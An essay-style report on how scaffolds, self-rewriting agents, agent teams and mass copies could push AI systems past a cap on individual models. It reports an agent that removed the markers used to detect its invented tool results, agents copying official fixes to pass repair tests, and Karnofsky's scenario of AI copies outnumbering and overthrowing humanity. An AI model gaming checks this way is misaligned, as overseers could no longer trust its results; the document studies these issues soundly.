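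Some large gaps don't have such a simple explanation. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 77 ordinary digital tasks, such as looking up information, planning and building things. The model completed 32.5% of them in Codex, 22.1% in Goose, 20.8% in Pi and 13.0% in Qwen Code. All four are working products, though the highest and lowest results differ by only 15 tasks.

Scaffolds differ more consistently in token use than in score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds using two models and found that scores differed by up to 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. As with a cascade, the saved tokens could go toward more attempts.

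A scaffold can also raise a score without improving ability. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. An examiner who missed the downloads would have credited the system with repairs it had copied.

### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

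People wrote all of these scaffolds, but a coding agent can also edit the program that runs it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built a system that does this repeatedly while the model's weights stay fixed. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

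It starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of tasks the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child agent.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks, starting with a few and adding more if it does well.
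5. If the child still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last step keeps agents that look unpromising but may lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%. In a separate run on programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were mostly practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole file, making more precise edits, and generating several solutions and choosing among them.

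The gains carried over to other models. Zhang and colleagues developed the repair agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it also beat the starting agent when they switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3-mini. This is compatible with Liu and Han's finding that the best scaffold depends on the model. Almost any model benefits from a decent file editor, but Liu and Han compared three mature products, whose differences are smaller and depend more on how each model tends to behave.

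Much of the rise from 20% to 50% also reflects a weak starting point. In October 2024, Anthropic had reported 49% on the full set of repairs for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a simple scaffold that its engineers wrote. The machine therefore roughly caught up with human engineers. One agent also cheated in an experiment that rewarded agents for no longer inventing the results of tools they had not run. It removed the markers that Zhang and colleagues used to detect the inventions.

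Later systems changed how the search works and what it can edit. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) selects agents by how well their descendants perform, because an agent's own score was a poor guide to whether its descendants would improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure people had designed for proposing improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang and other colleagues, lets the system rewrite that procedure, and reports gains beyond coding, such as in reviewing scientific papers. *Meta-Harness* (2026) has a coding agent search for better scaffolds using the code, scores and records of earlier ones. One scaffold it found for mathematics raised accuracy on olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search.

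Scaffold improvements are a problem for a cap on models because they happen after the test. Suppose examiners set a limit of 40% on these repairs and approve the starting system at 20%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run took about two weeks, so the system could exceed the limit within a month with the same weights. Ordinary scaffolds also change quickly. According to work that Liu and Han cite, popular ones put out more than two releases a day, far too many for an examiner to retest each time.

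These improvements do not continue indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues stopped after 80 rounds, so their experiment does not show where the gains would end. The clearest measured plateau is in the same study of releases. With a fixed model, 35 consecutive versions of one coding scaffold brought no significant gain, while the scaffold's token use nearly doubled. That scaffold was already mature, and its developers may have been working on things other than benchmark scores.

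### Whether newer models absorb the gains

Some researchers expect the problem to fade, because developers train each new model to do what earlier models needed a scaffold for, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. Later scores on ARC-AGI-2 support this view. Poetiq's scaffolded system set a record of 54% in December 2025, but by July 2026 DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, had scored 61.4%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. ARC Prize runs these models with no tools and no agent loop, so both newer models beat the older model and its scaffold without using a scaffold themselves.

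Coding studies also suggest that scaffolds matter less for stronger models. One study, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, found that a planning step improves accuracy in weaker models but mostly saves money in stronger ones. In *EverydayBench*, the gap between Codex and Qwen Code was 19.5 points with GPT-5.6 Luna but only 6.5 points with the newer GPT-6 Sol, even though Codex ran GPT-6 Sol at a higher reasoning setting. On Liu and Han's hard repairs, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks in every scaffold.

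ARC-AGI-3 is the main evidence against this view. The adapted settings added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and 37 points for GPT-6 Astra's best score in September. The two comparisons used different sets of games, but the gap clearly did not close. It was 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although a model that scores 100% cannot show a larger gain.

OpenAI's explanation is that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so they do badly when a scaffold removes it. Training can therefore make a model more dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models' scores varied far less. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic benefits similarly from developing Claude and Claude Code together, though they cannot confirm it with their data.

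The type of scaffold probably matters too. Elaborate scaffolds can help better models more, but Goemans and colleagues argue that basic aids help less as models improve. Most of the evidence that gains are shrinking comes from planning prompts and coding products, which are closer to basic aids than to elaborate scaffolds. Nobody seems to have tested the most elaborate systems across several generations of models under equal budgets.

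Even if newer models absorb every useful scaffold, this would give little reassurance under a cap. The objection assumes that models keep improving, which a cap is meant to prevent once they reach the limit. A developer whose model is already at the limit could not train it to absorb a scaffold's gains without pushing it over. The developer could still improve the scaffold, and would have more reason to do so than developers have now.

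## Teams of agents compared with a single agent

A developer who cannot change a model can still run more copies of it and let them divide the work. When researchers give a team and a single agent the same resources, the single agent often does better. But a team with far more resources can solve very hard problems. In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in under four days.

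### The controlled comparison

Kim and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, testing single agents against independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams. The teams differ in who can message whom and in how they check work. An independent team joins its agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralized or hybrid team, an orchestrator checks the agents' outputs and can start another round. Members of a decentralized team debate one another's answers until they reach a consensus.

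The study covered six benchmarks and nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On four of the benchmarks, Kim and colleagues ran all nine models as a single agent and in each of the four teams, for 180 configurations. Anthropic withdrew one of its models before Kim and colleagues ran the other two benchmarks, so those used eight models and added 80 configurations, for a total of 260. The prompts and tools were the same throughout, and single agents and teams had similar budgets, averaging about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

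The table shows how two of the team structures changed the single agent's score, averaged over the models.

| Task | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | −35% | no change |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
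| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

These changes are relative. The largest gain, 80.8%, was in financial analysis, where the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest loss, 70.0%, was in planning, where the score fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. Decentralized teams did best on web search, gaining 9.2%, and on office tasks, gaining 5.6%. Across all the tasks and structures, using a team lowered scores by an average of only 0.3%.

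The independent teams made weak use of independent copies, because the collecting step could not vote or test anything. These results are therefore little evidence about repeated sampling with a good checker.

### Why a team can do worse

The planning task shows how dividing work among agents can waste effort. A single agent asked to make a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. Financial analysis is much better suited to a team, because one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third studies the company's operations, and none of them needs the others' results until the end.

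Coordination also takes more turns, which leaves fewer tokens for each turn when the budget is fixed. Single agents took 7.2 turns per task on average, centralized teams took 27.7 and hybrid teams took 44.3. A budget of 4,800 tokens therefore allows about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent, 170 for the centralized team and 110 for the hybrid. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, and it predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. They conclude that under a fixed budget each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. When they tested teams of up to nine, though, the weaker of two Google models did best with seven agents.

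Messages lose information as well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this point with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team would make from C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent that has C could always write the messages itself and then do whatever their recipients would have done. Its lowest possible error rate therefore can't be higher than theirs.

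The inequality assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of C, but real models overlook things in long prompts, and some tasks involve more material than fits in one prompt. The inequality also doesn't account for computation. A large number determines its prime factors, so a message listing them adds no information in this sense, but it could save the recipient years of calculation. Much of what a team member can usefully send is the result of computation like this.

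Tran and Kiela tested the assumption that a single agent makes perfect use of its prompt by damaging the prompt. When they replaced 70% of its tokens with random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps did better than a single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead.

### Errors that nobody checks

A team can also spread its members' mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralized teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralized teams by 4.4. They attribute the difference to checking, since an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer and agents that debate can challenge one another.

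These figures are estimates, from the records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Independent teams, for example, failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents. The ranking is still plausible, but amplification by itself did not significantly predict a system's score once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measurements.

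### The 45% threshold

Teams tend to add less when the single agent is already good. One estimate is that adding agents starts to hurt once the single agent scores above about 45%. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but the team still needs just as much coordination.

The threshold correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, all in software repair or command-line work. Each pairing had only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 points either way. The tendency also has clear exceptions. Decentralized teams improved on single agents that scored 62.9% on office tasks, and centralized teams did worse than single agents that scored 34.4% on command-line work. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the study, calls the threshold "a practical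 selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

The statistical model behind it has a modest fit, explaining about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of how teams communicate added very little. The full model is better at ranking structures than at predicting scores, and it picked the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations.

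If the threshold holds more widely, it is a problem for a cap on individual models. A capped model scores badly on the tasks the cap is meant to keep out of reach, and those are the tasks where a team should have the most room to help.

### Agents that serve customers

In October 2026, Yang and Shi's *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* tested the threshold in a setting the original study had left out. The agents had to follow a written company policy while handling requests from airline, retail and telecom customers, who were played by another language model. In the team, an orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the company's records, and a third advised on policy. The team could use up to four times as many tokens as the single agent needed for a fairly long conversation.

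The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and industry that passed the basic technical checks, and it tied in the other. In the main analysis, the average loss was 28 points. Two pairings were clearly below the 45% threshold, where the team should have helped, but it lost by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the team matched the single agent in one of these pairings, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still lost by 10 points in the other.

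Yang and Shi report a serious flaw in the team they built. The orchestrator had to write instructions for tools whose descriptions only the second agent could see. As a result, of the orders to change a record, the second agent carried out only 25% exactly as written, although the research plan had required 90%. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 13 of 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with the fix.

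Yang and Shi also had a single agent follow the team's routine of planning and reviewing, with the same token limit. In one of the pairings below the threshold, this agent scored 36%, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team, so the routine itself did not hurt the team. But this agent could see the tools and the team's planner could not, so the loss could come either from dividing the work or from hiding the tools from the planner. In another pairing, the team scored 11% and the single agent 91%, which looks more like a broken team than the normal loss from coordination. The experiment is a good reason to test the 45% rule before applying it in new settings, but it is much weaker evidence of what a well-built team could do for customers.

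### Comparisons at equal cost

Many reports of successful teams don't show whether the team was better organised or simply did more computing. To separate these explanations, Tran and Kiela gave every system the same limit on reasoning tokens. Using four models, they compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. The table gives average accuracy for the single agent and two of the teams. In the sequential team, agents work through a plan step by step. In the debate team, two agents answer and then criticise each other.

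| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent leads at every token limit except the lowest, which leaves too little room for useful reasoning. However, it hardly improves after 1,000 tokens, while the debate team keeps gaining and almost catches up. Single agents also often used far fewer tokens than they were allowed. The results therefore support a single agent as the default for this kind of question at these budgets, but they don't show what would happen at budgets thousands of times larger.

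*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that automatically design teams of agents with a single model that answers five times and takes a majority vote. On science questions, software repair and web research, the majority vote usually did as well as the teams or better, and some of the teams cost ten times as much. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where teams improved the results of the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

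Many of these teams involved little collaboration. In one system, the agents agreed immediately on more than 90% of questions when they ran on GPT-5. Another system produced 14 final designs, half of which ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. The five-answer vote is itself a composite system, although Jwalapuram and colleagues count it as a single agent. Their results therefore count against elaborate designs but don't settle whether running a model many times can take it past a cap.

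In the same study, no team built from GPT-4o matched GPT-5 working alone and voting over five of its own answers, even though GPT-5 used less than half as many tokens. A cap set between the two models would have held against all of these teams.

That result might not have held against a better-designed team. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote a test that splits easily into separate tasks. The system must search tables of share prices and work out which investor reaches a profit target first. They designed a team for it by hand. One agent worked out the structure of the problem, others found the prices and did the calculations for each investor, and ordinary software assigned the work and picked the winner. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0% to 96.5% at about the same cost as the vote. The open model GPT-OSS rose from 26.1% to 36.1%, and GPT-4o did not improve because it kept making mistakes in finding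 prices and calculating.

This qualifies the idea that weak agents have the most to gain. A team helps most when a model fails at the whole task but can do its parts, as was the case with GPT-5 here. People had already divided the task into those parts, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

Some teams fail because their members cooperate badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes research in which two models working together did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave eight models a task in which they lost nothing by sharing information, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing helped those models. Cooperation therefore seems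 to be partly separate from problem-solving ability, and a developer might improve a team by training its members to share information, even if their scores on solo tests stayed the same.

### Spending more tokens

Companies that build teams of agents usually want the best result they can afford, so they do not hold the budget fixed. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one such product from 2025. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, typically three to five, which search at the same time and report back. The lead agent then decides whether to start more. On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Opus 4 leading smaller Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. For example, the team could list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched one company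 after another and failed.

This counts as a gain over the ceiling, since the team beat its strongest member. But Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. These correlations do not show that extra tokens alone would produce the same scores, since harder questions may also lead agents to use more tokens.

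Anthropic's teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Because a team used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent, the 90.2% gain doesn't show which would perform better if both used the same number.

One agent cannot always use those extra tokens well. Its prompt has a maximum length (200,000 tokens for Anthropic's lead agent), and it has to do one thing at a time. Subagents each have their own prompt and can work in parallel. Anthropic adds that teams are a poor fit for work where every agent needs the same context or depends heavily on the others, and that this includes most coding. That agrees with Kim and colleagues' results on software repair.

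### Ten thousand agents

The largest known case is in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. The proof assistant Lean verified a formal version of the proof.

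According to an outline published by OpenAI, the company divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution as a starting point and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

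The agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion output tokens on this problem, roughly 27 million times the reasoning budget of one attempt in Kim and colleagues' study. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so most of the output went into working on the problem rather than communicating. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which implies about $6.5 million for this one.

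Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI adopted a method he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge were using. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public.

OpenAI's outline leaves out most of what we would need to judge how much the team contributed, including who assigned work within the group of 10,000, how agents decided which messages to read, and how many of them produced anything that ended up in the proof. OpenAI also has not reported giving the same problem, with the same starting hints, to one agent, to 100, or to 10,000 that could not communicate. A group of 100 agents solved a related problem, but that result can't serve as a comparison because the problem was different. A few hundred agents might have found the proof in a month, or one agent in the group might have had the decisive idea almost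 by itself.

The model is an even bigger obstacle to drawing conclusions about ceilings. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and switched to a further-trained version during the run. A cap at the level of a skilled human might well have ruled that model out. The result is strong evidence that a very large team of very strong agents can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but weak evidence about what the same number of capped agents could do.

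### Efficiency and reach

A team of agents can lose to a single agent in every comparison at equal cost and still matter more for the ceiling on what a system can do. In an invented example, a problem has 1,000 possible approaches, and only one works. A single agent can test an approach for $1 but has time for only 50 before a deadline. A team of 1,000 agents works in parallel and never tests the same approach twice, but coordination doubles its cost to $2 per approach.

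With $50 to spend, the single agent tests 50 approaches and has a 5% chance of success, while the team tests 25 and has a 2.5% chance. A study that matched their budgets at $50 would correctly report that the single agent is twice as likely to succeed. With $2,000, the team tests all 1,000 approaches and always succeeds, while the single agent still runs out of time after 50.

Time was a constraint in the Navier–Stokes case. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years at the same speed. A single agent that used its tokens twice as efficiently would still have needed about 50 years.

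Comparing a team with a single agent on the same budget is the right test for a company deciding how to spend its money, and for a researcher who wants to know whether the team's organisation adds anything. But a cap concerns the most that anyone could get from permitted models. A developer trying to exceed it has no reason to keep to a single agent's budget, so even an inefficient team can breach the cap.

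The example also shows that coordination may matter less than total spending. Suppose the $2,000 paid for 40 agents that never communicated, each testing 50 approaches at random. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Banning messages between agents would therefore achieve little here, though it would achieve more on problems where each result builds on earlier ones, as when OpenAI's staff gave the agents working on Navier–Stokes the solution to the related problem.

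More resources do not guarantee success, however. Yang and Shi's team of agents at best matched a single agent after they removed the team's token limit, and no budget would help a team whose members all fail at the same essential step. The studies with weaker models used at most a few dozen agents and small budgets, while the one run with thousands of agents used a far stronger model than any in those studies. To learn how far capped models could go, researchers would have to test the same modest model with anywhere from one to 10,000 agents, on problems it cannot solve alone. They would also need to give the same budget to copies that do not communicate, to see how much of any gain came from teamwork.

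## Whether many human-level parts make a superhuman whole

Without tests of large numbers of modest models, predictions about what they could do together rest on theory and on comparisons with groups of people. The main disagreement is over whether a large amount of ordinary thinking can replace better thinking.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a mind could far surpass ours. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and much smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Bostrom compares the gap between such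 a mind and people to the gap between people and other animals.

If every model has to stay at human level, no single model can be a quality superintelligence. The cap does much less to limit how fast models work or how many work together. A model that writes a competent legal brief in two minutes scores the same as a lawyer who takes two days, unless the test is timed, and a collective of models passes as long as each member does.

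*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, argues that making a thinker faster is usually worth more than adding more thinkers. Someone who thinks and types ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one. A group needs work that can be divided, and its members have to spend time communicating. The guide's one possible exception is a group whose members have different knowledge and approaches. Under a cap on models, a developer could run many models and run them fast, limited mainly by hardware.

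Bostrom also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. A cap would block part of that route, because a population of capped AI researchers could design a quality superintelligence but could not lawfully train it. They could still improve their own tools, scaffolds and organisation.

### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the best-known version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He argues that if AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinated to overthrow humanity, they could win by outnumbering us. The number of copies matters for a capability cap regardless of their goals.

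It depends on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained the system could then run it for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. By his comparison, this is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

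Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and chose values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. They are rough, but his argument can hold even if they are far off. If training took only 10²⁶ operations and each copy needed as much computing power as he assumed, the computation used for training could run about 32,000 copies for a year, still as many as the employees of a large company.

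A similar calculation works for language models. As a rule of thumb, training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. The computation used for training could therefore generate about 3D tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion, or roughly 350 times what OpenAI's agents wrote while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to read prompts, which can be large for agents, and the growing amount that developers use for later stages of training.

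The population would also grow. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better chips, more investment and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11). It separately estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Capping each model's abilities would not by itself stop either trend.

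Copies have other advantages over employees. They don't tire, and a company can pause them when it has no work for them. It can also copy an agent's memory along with its weights, so after one agent has spent a week learning a large program, a thousand agents can start the next day with all its notes. *From AGI to ASI* adds that identical systems could share what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights. Unlike sharing notes, this would create a new model, which an examiner would have to test.

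*From AGI to ASI* requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts' effort comes to a few hundred thousand person-years, about a thousandth of Karnofsky's total. The paper says it is hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would together be superintelligent. But that is a judgement about what the labour could achieve, which a count of person-years doesn't measure. Some of the work would also have to wait for factories and physical experiments, however many copies were available to plan them.

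### The argument from depth

The opposing view is that some problems require one mind to hold many difficult ideas at once, and that no number of shallower minds can replace it. The fullest debate on this was about HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), a scheme by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

HCH starts with a person who has to answer a question in a limited time, such as a day. He can send smaller questions to copies of himself, who can do the same. If everyone asks ten questions and there are six levels below the top, the tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 people, who do about 3,000 years of work in total if each works for a day. Each person sees only the question he was given, the questions he asked, and the answers to them.

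Christiano wanted to use such trees to make AI both more capable and safe. In his full plan, developers would train a model to imitate the whole tree, put that model in the person's place and repeat the process. A cap on models would stop the process once the imitation exceeded the cap, but it would allow the tree itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticised the plan in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines copies of a clever agent that runs for only one day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of the day. He asks how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

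Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and it helps to know how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. For a network with a million weights, the full table of those changes, the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods get the necessary information without writing out the table, for example by comparing the slope at two nearby points. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the idea in a design, let alone invent it.

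The agents could succeed by carrying out a smarter AI's program one step at a time, without any of them understanding it. Yudkowsky compares them to a trained dog operating a computer. As with a small model doing a large model's arithmetic, someone would have to supply the program. He also argues that the agents' good intentions would not carry over to the whole, because they can't steer a process they don't understand. By the same reasoning, capping each agent's understanding does not cap the system's if the system can understand something that none of its agents does.

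Yudkowsky's other objection is about judgement. Suppose a network plays better Go the longer it thinks, but only up to a point. Training a second network to start where the first stopped will not get past that point unless something outside the network can tell good moves from bad ones. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, avoided this problem because the rules of Go decide who has won. A population of capped models without a reliable checker can judge its answers only by its members' opinions, so it faces the same limit.

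Christiano agreed that his scheme could not do better than one person thinking for as long as they liked. He did not think this mattered much, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. He said the remaining disagreement was about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it with experiments. Yudkowsky was much more optimistic about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos than about people of below-average intelligence who each live for a day.

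Today's models have something in common with both. A model at the level of a skilled human can already do calculus, so it starts far ahead of Yudkowsky's agents. But its weights don't change as it works, so each new call can get recent discoveries only from its prompt. A prompt of 200,000 tokens holds about as much text as a long textbook. That is probably enough to explain most individual discoveries, but perhaps not a new field that takes a student years to absorb. It is harder to say whether any member of the population would make the discovery in the first place.

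### Experiments on factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea behind HCH, which it called "factored cognition". It asked whether people could do complex thinking together if each saw only a small part of the problem. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps.

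The method could identify some bad arguments, because a false claim often needed at least one implausible step. But participants frequently disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The result is discouraging for HCH, whose trees would be far larger, though Ought thought that better instructions and more kinds of evidence would help. The experiment tested only whether people could check arguments, not find them.

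Ought later replaced the people with language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues divided questions about research papers into smaller steps, looked for the steps that failed and divided those further. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% in describing the placebo used in a medical trial, and from 53% to 70% in judging whether patients had kept to their treatment. These are large gains on useful tasks, but the researchers themselves decided how to divide the work, and the tasks mostly required careful reading. Neither experiment comes close to testing whether a group can form an idea that none of its members could form alone.

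### What groups of people achieve

Small groups can beat their best members on some problems. In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) asked 760 students to work out which digit from 0 to 9 each of ten letters stood for. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of students working alone, while pairs only matched the better of two. The puzzle suits groups because when one member proposes a good next step, the others can recognize it.

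Researchers agree less on how far a group's ability depends on its members' ability. For *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five. A group's general performance correlated at only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of its smartest member. In *Smart Groups of Smart People*, however, Bates and Gupta (2017) found that members' IQ scores explained about 80% of the differences between groups. A ceiling on members would limit the group much more effectively if Bates and Gupta are right than if Woolley and colleagues are, in which case evaluators would learn little about the group by testing its members separately.

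Better organisation can also raise output without better workers. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reports an experiment in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave some Indian textile factories free advice on practices such as quality control and stock-keeping. Their productivity rose by 17% in the first year. That gain is valuable for a factory, but it is far smaller than the difference between human and superhuman.

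Research communities show what happens when numbers grow much further. In later work cited in *From AGI to ASI*, Bloom and colleagues estimated that improving computer chips at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued about why science has such diminishing returns. One blamed organisation, saying that scientists can't read or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. Another, who worked on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries run out. His field's first experiments were fairly simple, but a few years later a publishable one required stacking several flawless layers and then destroying the surface beneath them. He also doubted that science would keep its pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

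Better communication among AI copies might solve an organisational problem, but it would not make the remaining discoveries easier. Running more copies could still compensate for that difficulty for a while. *From AGI to ASI* points out that a company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving computers from other work, whereas training a human researcher takes years.

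Large groups may also be better at some kinds of research than others. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. It found that small teams more often took a field in a new direction, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. This fits the argument from depth but doesn't prove it, because large teams may choose safer projects for other reasons, such as funding.

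In 1999, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries together played one game of chess against Garry Kasparov, the world's top-rated player. For each move, they had a day to discuss the position on an internet forum and vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

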